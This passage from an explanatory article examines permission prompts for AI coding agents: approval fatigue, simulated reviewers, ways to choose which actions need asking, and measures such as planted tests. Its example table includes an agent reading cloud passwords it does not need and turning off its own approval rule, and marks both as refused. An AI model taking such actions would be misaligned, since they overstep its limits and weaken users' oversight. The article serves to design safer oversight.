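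These missing refusals probably don't explain the whole gap. The "never" rules blocked 31 cases of overreach, and the "allow" rules let 15 run. If people had been prompted for all of these, refusing the 31 and approving the 15, the approval rate would have been 60%, still well above the rates in the other two groups.

However, the groups also differed in when they made decisions and how many prompts they saw, and nobody asked participants why they approved. Writing rules may have made participants feel they had already dealt with the risks, but that can't be tested with the study's data. Some of the rules group joined later, without random assignment. Among the people assigned at random, the gap between writing rules and approving everything was 25.0 points, so the people who joined later don't explain the result.

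### The simulations assume that attention recovers

*Approve What, Exactly?* includes a simulation in which each prompt makes the reviewer more likely to approve the next one. At a moderate level of this fatigue, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the agent asked about everything and 62% when it asked about nothing. When it asked only about payment amounts and new payees, the simulated reviewer made fewer mistakes, but attacks still succeeded in 31% of sessions. Harmful actions that no longer triggered a prompt accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points, which offset most of the benefit of fewer mistakes.

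In the model, the ranking of the policies changes with the assumed level of fatigue. The model used no data from human reviewers, so its results are not evidence about people.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* makes a similar point by simulating a reviewer for 125 coding actions, two-thirds of which its author labeled as needing approval or a block. In one version, the reviewer made no mistakes for the first 25 prompts, then its reliability fell by 2 percentage points with each further prompt, to a minimum of 20%. Asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy asked about 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. When the reviewer stayed reliable for 50 prompts, the best policy asked about 72% and let 22% through.

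Both models assume that reviewers do better when they see fewer prompts, so neither can show that real people would. They are more useful for showing how much the results depend on which prompts remain.

### Users who are rarely asked may lose track of the work

Fewer prompts could also make each one harder to judge. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies a 1983 argument about automation to AI agents. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less they know about its current state. The operator is then poorly prepared when they have to step in.

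For example, an agent might work alone for two hours and then ask to delete a folder. A user who had approved each step would probably know what the folder was for, while one who had been in meetings would have to work it out. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research about automation and did not run an experiment with permission prompts, so it isn't clear how large this effect would be.

One response is to have users check the work at intervals. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) asked 48 people to supervise simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. People checked the work only at the end in some trials, while in others they also checked it at points a model chose to minimize the total time. The model estimated the agent's chance of a mistake at each step, then compared the time a check takes with the time needed to find a mistake later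 and redo the work that followed it.

The shopping task had eight steps, and the model used an assumed accuracy of 87.5% for each one. At that rate, the agent has only a 34% chance of finishing without a mistake (0.875⁸), so it makes sense to check its work before the end.

People finished 13.5% faster on average with the extra checks, and 81% preferred them. The checks cut completion time by about 29% when the mistake came early but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. Each check also took 38% less time, because people had fewer steps to consider. This gives some support to the idea that people judge an agent's work more easily when they have kept track of it.

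The study doesn't show that people become more careful when prompts are rare, because it compared a few checks with a single check at the end. Six of every seven trials also contained a mistake, far more than most developers would expect among their prompts. The model minimizes time rather than harm, so it would almost never schedule a check for a disaster that happens once in 10,000 actions. A check is also too late if a file is already gone or a password has already leaked. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require checks for high-stakes actions no matter how accurate the agent seems.

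### Ways to choose which prompts to keep

| Basis for asking | When the user gets a prompt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Nobody could undo the action | The same command may be reversible in one project but not in another |
| Consequence | The action would spend, send, delete or reveal something | Broad categories mix wanted and unwanted actions |
| Plan | Before the work starts | A plan leaves out details and may change |
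| Checkpoints | At chosen points during the work | The harm may already have happened |
| Uncertainty | An automated reviewer can't decide | Confident mistakes never reach the user |

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, by Wang, Li and Tian, reviewed 21 agent products and found drawbacks in every method they used to reduce prompts. "Always allow" buttons gradually widen what an agent can do, and only two of the products offered a way to narrow it. Running actions in a sandbox works only if someone has set the right limits. Approving a whole plan is easier than approving each step, but it hides the individual actions.

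Wang and colleagues thought it best to ask users for permission based on estimated risk. One research system stopped every targeted attack in its tests, and the amount of useful work it completed fell by only 2%. No product in the survey had adopted the full method by April 2026, but Kiro has since introduced a reviewer that refers unclear actions to the user.

Reversible actions are probably the best place to start, because users don't need to approve an action in advance if they can easily undo it. For these, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and an option to undo the action afterwards. But reversibility has to cover information as well as files, since nobody can take back a leaked password.

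Sorting actions by consequence is easier for users to understand than sorting them by command, but the product must be able to identify those consequences. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each file, so it can catch cases like the raw invoice data sent to the auditor. It detected 89.2% of the 120 violations in their tests. When it also blocked the actions it flagged, the share of runs with one agent that ended in an unsafe effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

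Reviewing an agent's plan is a good way to catch misunderstandings but a less reliable way to catch harm. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed an agent would do what its plan said. But a plan to "clean up old branches" doesn't specify which branches the agent will treat as old.

Prompting the user only when an automated reviewer has low confidence misses the errors it makes with high confidence. Yan built a separate classifier that sorts an agent's tools by what they can do. In a simulation where users had forbidden a whole category, it failed to block 14% of the tools in that category. Sending its low-confidence decisions to the user reduced that only to 11%, because the classifier had high confidence in most of its mistakes. Unnecessary interruptions rose from 4% to 7%.

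People may also disagree about which actions are risky. *Oversight Has a Capacity* had a language model judge the same 125 actions in three roles. It called 45 safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 safe as a pragmatic one. These reviewers were simulated, but two developers could easily disagree as much about whether an agent should install a package without asking. The paper's automated guard could catch every dangerous action only by also asking about nearly every safe one.

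### Sorting ten actions from a coding task

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing date test and push the fix to a new branch called `fix-dates`. The agent works in a sandbox that limits commands to the project folder and blocks network access except to the project's usual code host. The user has an hour of uncommitted work in other files.

Here "refuse" means that the product blocks the action and offers no approval button. The user can still carry it out by hand.

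| Proposed action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the test and the date code | Run | It changes nothing, and the files contain no secrets |
| Edit the date code | Run | The user can inspect and undo the edit |
| Run the tests | Run | The sandbox limits what the test code can reach |
| Delete the `dist/` folder | Run | The next build will recreate it |
| Push the fix to `fix-dates` | Run | The user asked for this, and a new branch overwrites nothing |
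| Install a calendar library | Ask | It brings in outside code that the task may not need |
| Discard all uncommitted changes | Ask | It would destroy an hour of the user's work |
| Restructure a test database shared with colleagues | Ask | It could disrupt their work, and the user may know whether anyone is using it |
| Read cloud passwords in the home folder | Refuse | The task doesn't need them, and nobody can undo a leak |
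| Turn off its own approval rule for the main branch | Refuse | It would remove a protection from every later action |

The wording of the commands isn't enough to sort them this way. Deleting `dist/` should trigger a prompt if the folder holds the only copy of an old release. The product could discard uncommitted changes without a prompt if it saved a copy first. If it does prompt, it should list the files that the user would lose, because `git reset --hard` doesn't show them.

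In Yan's experiment, "never" rules stopped every case of overreach they covered, while two-thirds of the cases that reached a prompt went ahead. But the rules also blocked 11 necessary actions, so a product should refuse outright only what ordinary tasks almost never require. Reading passwords is a good candidate, since most practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said they would never let an agent access sensitive data.

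Reasonable users would change some of these decisions. Someone working on a throwaway prototype might let the agent install any library, while a bank might refuse all new ones. The default matters most for people who never open the settings.

### What to measure after cutting prompts

Since cutting harmless prompts lowers the approval rate by itself, vendors need other measures to tell whether the change worked.

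- **Catch rate on planted tests.** The product occasionally shows a dangerous request that can't run, records the answer and then tells the user it was a test. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors. If the true catch rate is near 50%, 400 users with one test each would measure it to within about 5 percentage points. The tests should include subtle requests as well as obvious ones, and vendors should report how often the same users refuse harmless prompts.
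- **Refusals by type of action.** If users refuse 2 of 5,000 test runs but 30 of 200 deletions, the prompts for deletions are probably more useful. For types that nobody refuses, planted tests can show whether users are still reading the prompts.
- **Harm found later.** Vendors should count lost files, leaked passwords and damaged systems per 1,000 tasks, including harm from actions that ran without a prompt. Counting harm per prompt would be misleading, because the number of prompts has changed.

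Planted tests can change how carefully people review. Users should agree to the tests in advance, and people who know tests are coming may read more carefully. Frequent tests also make dangerous requests more common, which could raise the catch rate. That would be good for safety, but the result wouldn't apply to users who get no tests.

Vendors also need to check a random sample of the actions that no longer trigger prompts, because some harm takes months to surface. Even if experts examine 1,000 of these actions and find nothing harmful, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 0.3%. At an average loss of $10,000, that would be $30 of expected damage per action, compared with a cost of about 28 cents per prompt under the earlier assumptions. The audit should therefore sample more heavily from the actions that could do the most damage.

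For each harmful action that went through, the vendor should record whether the user approved it or never saw a prompt. If users approved most of them, the vendor should improve the prompts or have something else review those actions. If most of them ran without a prompt, the vendor needs a better way to choose when to ask.
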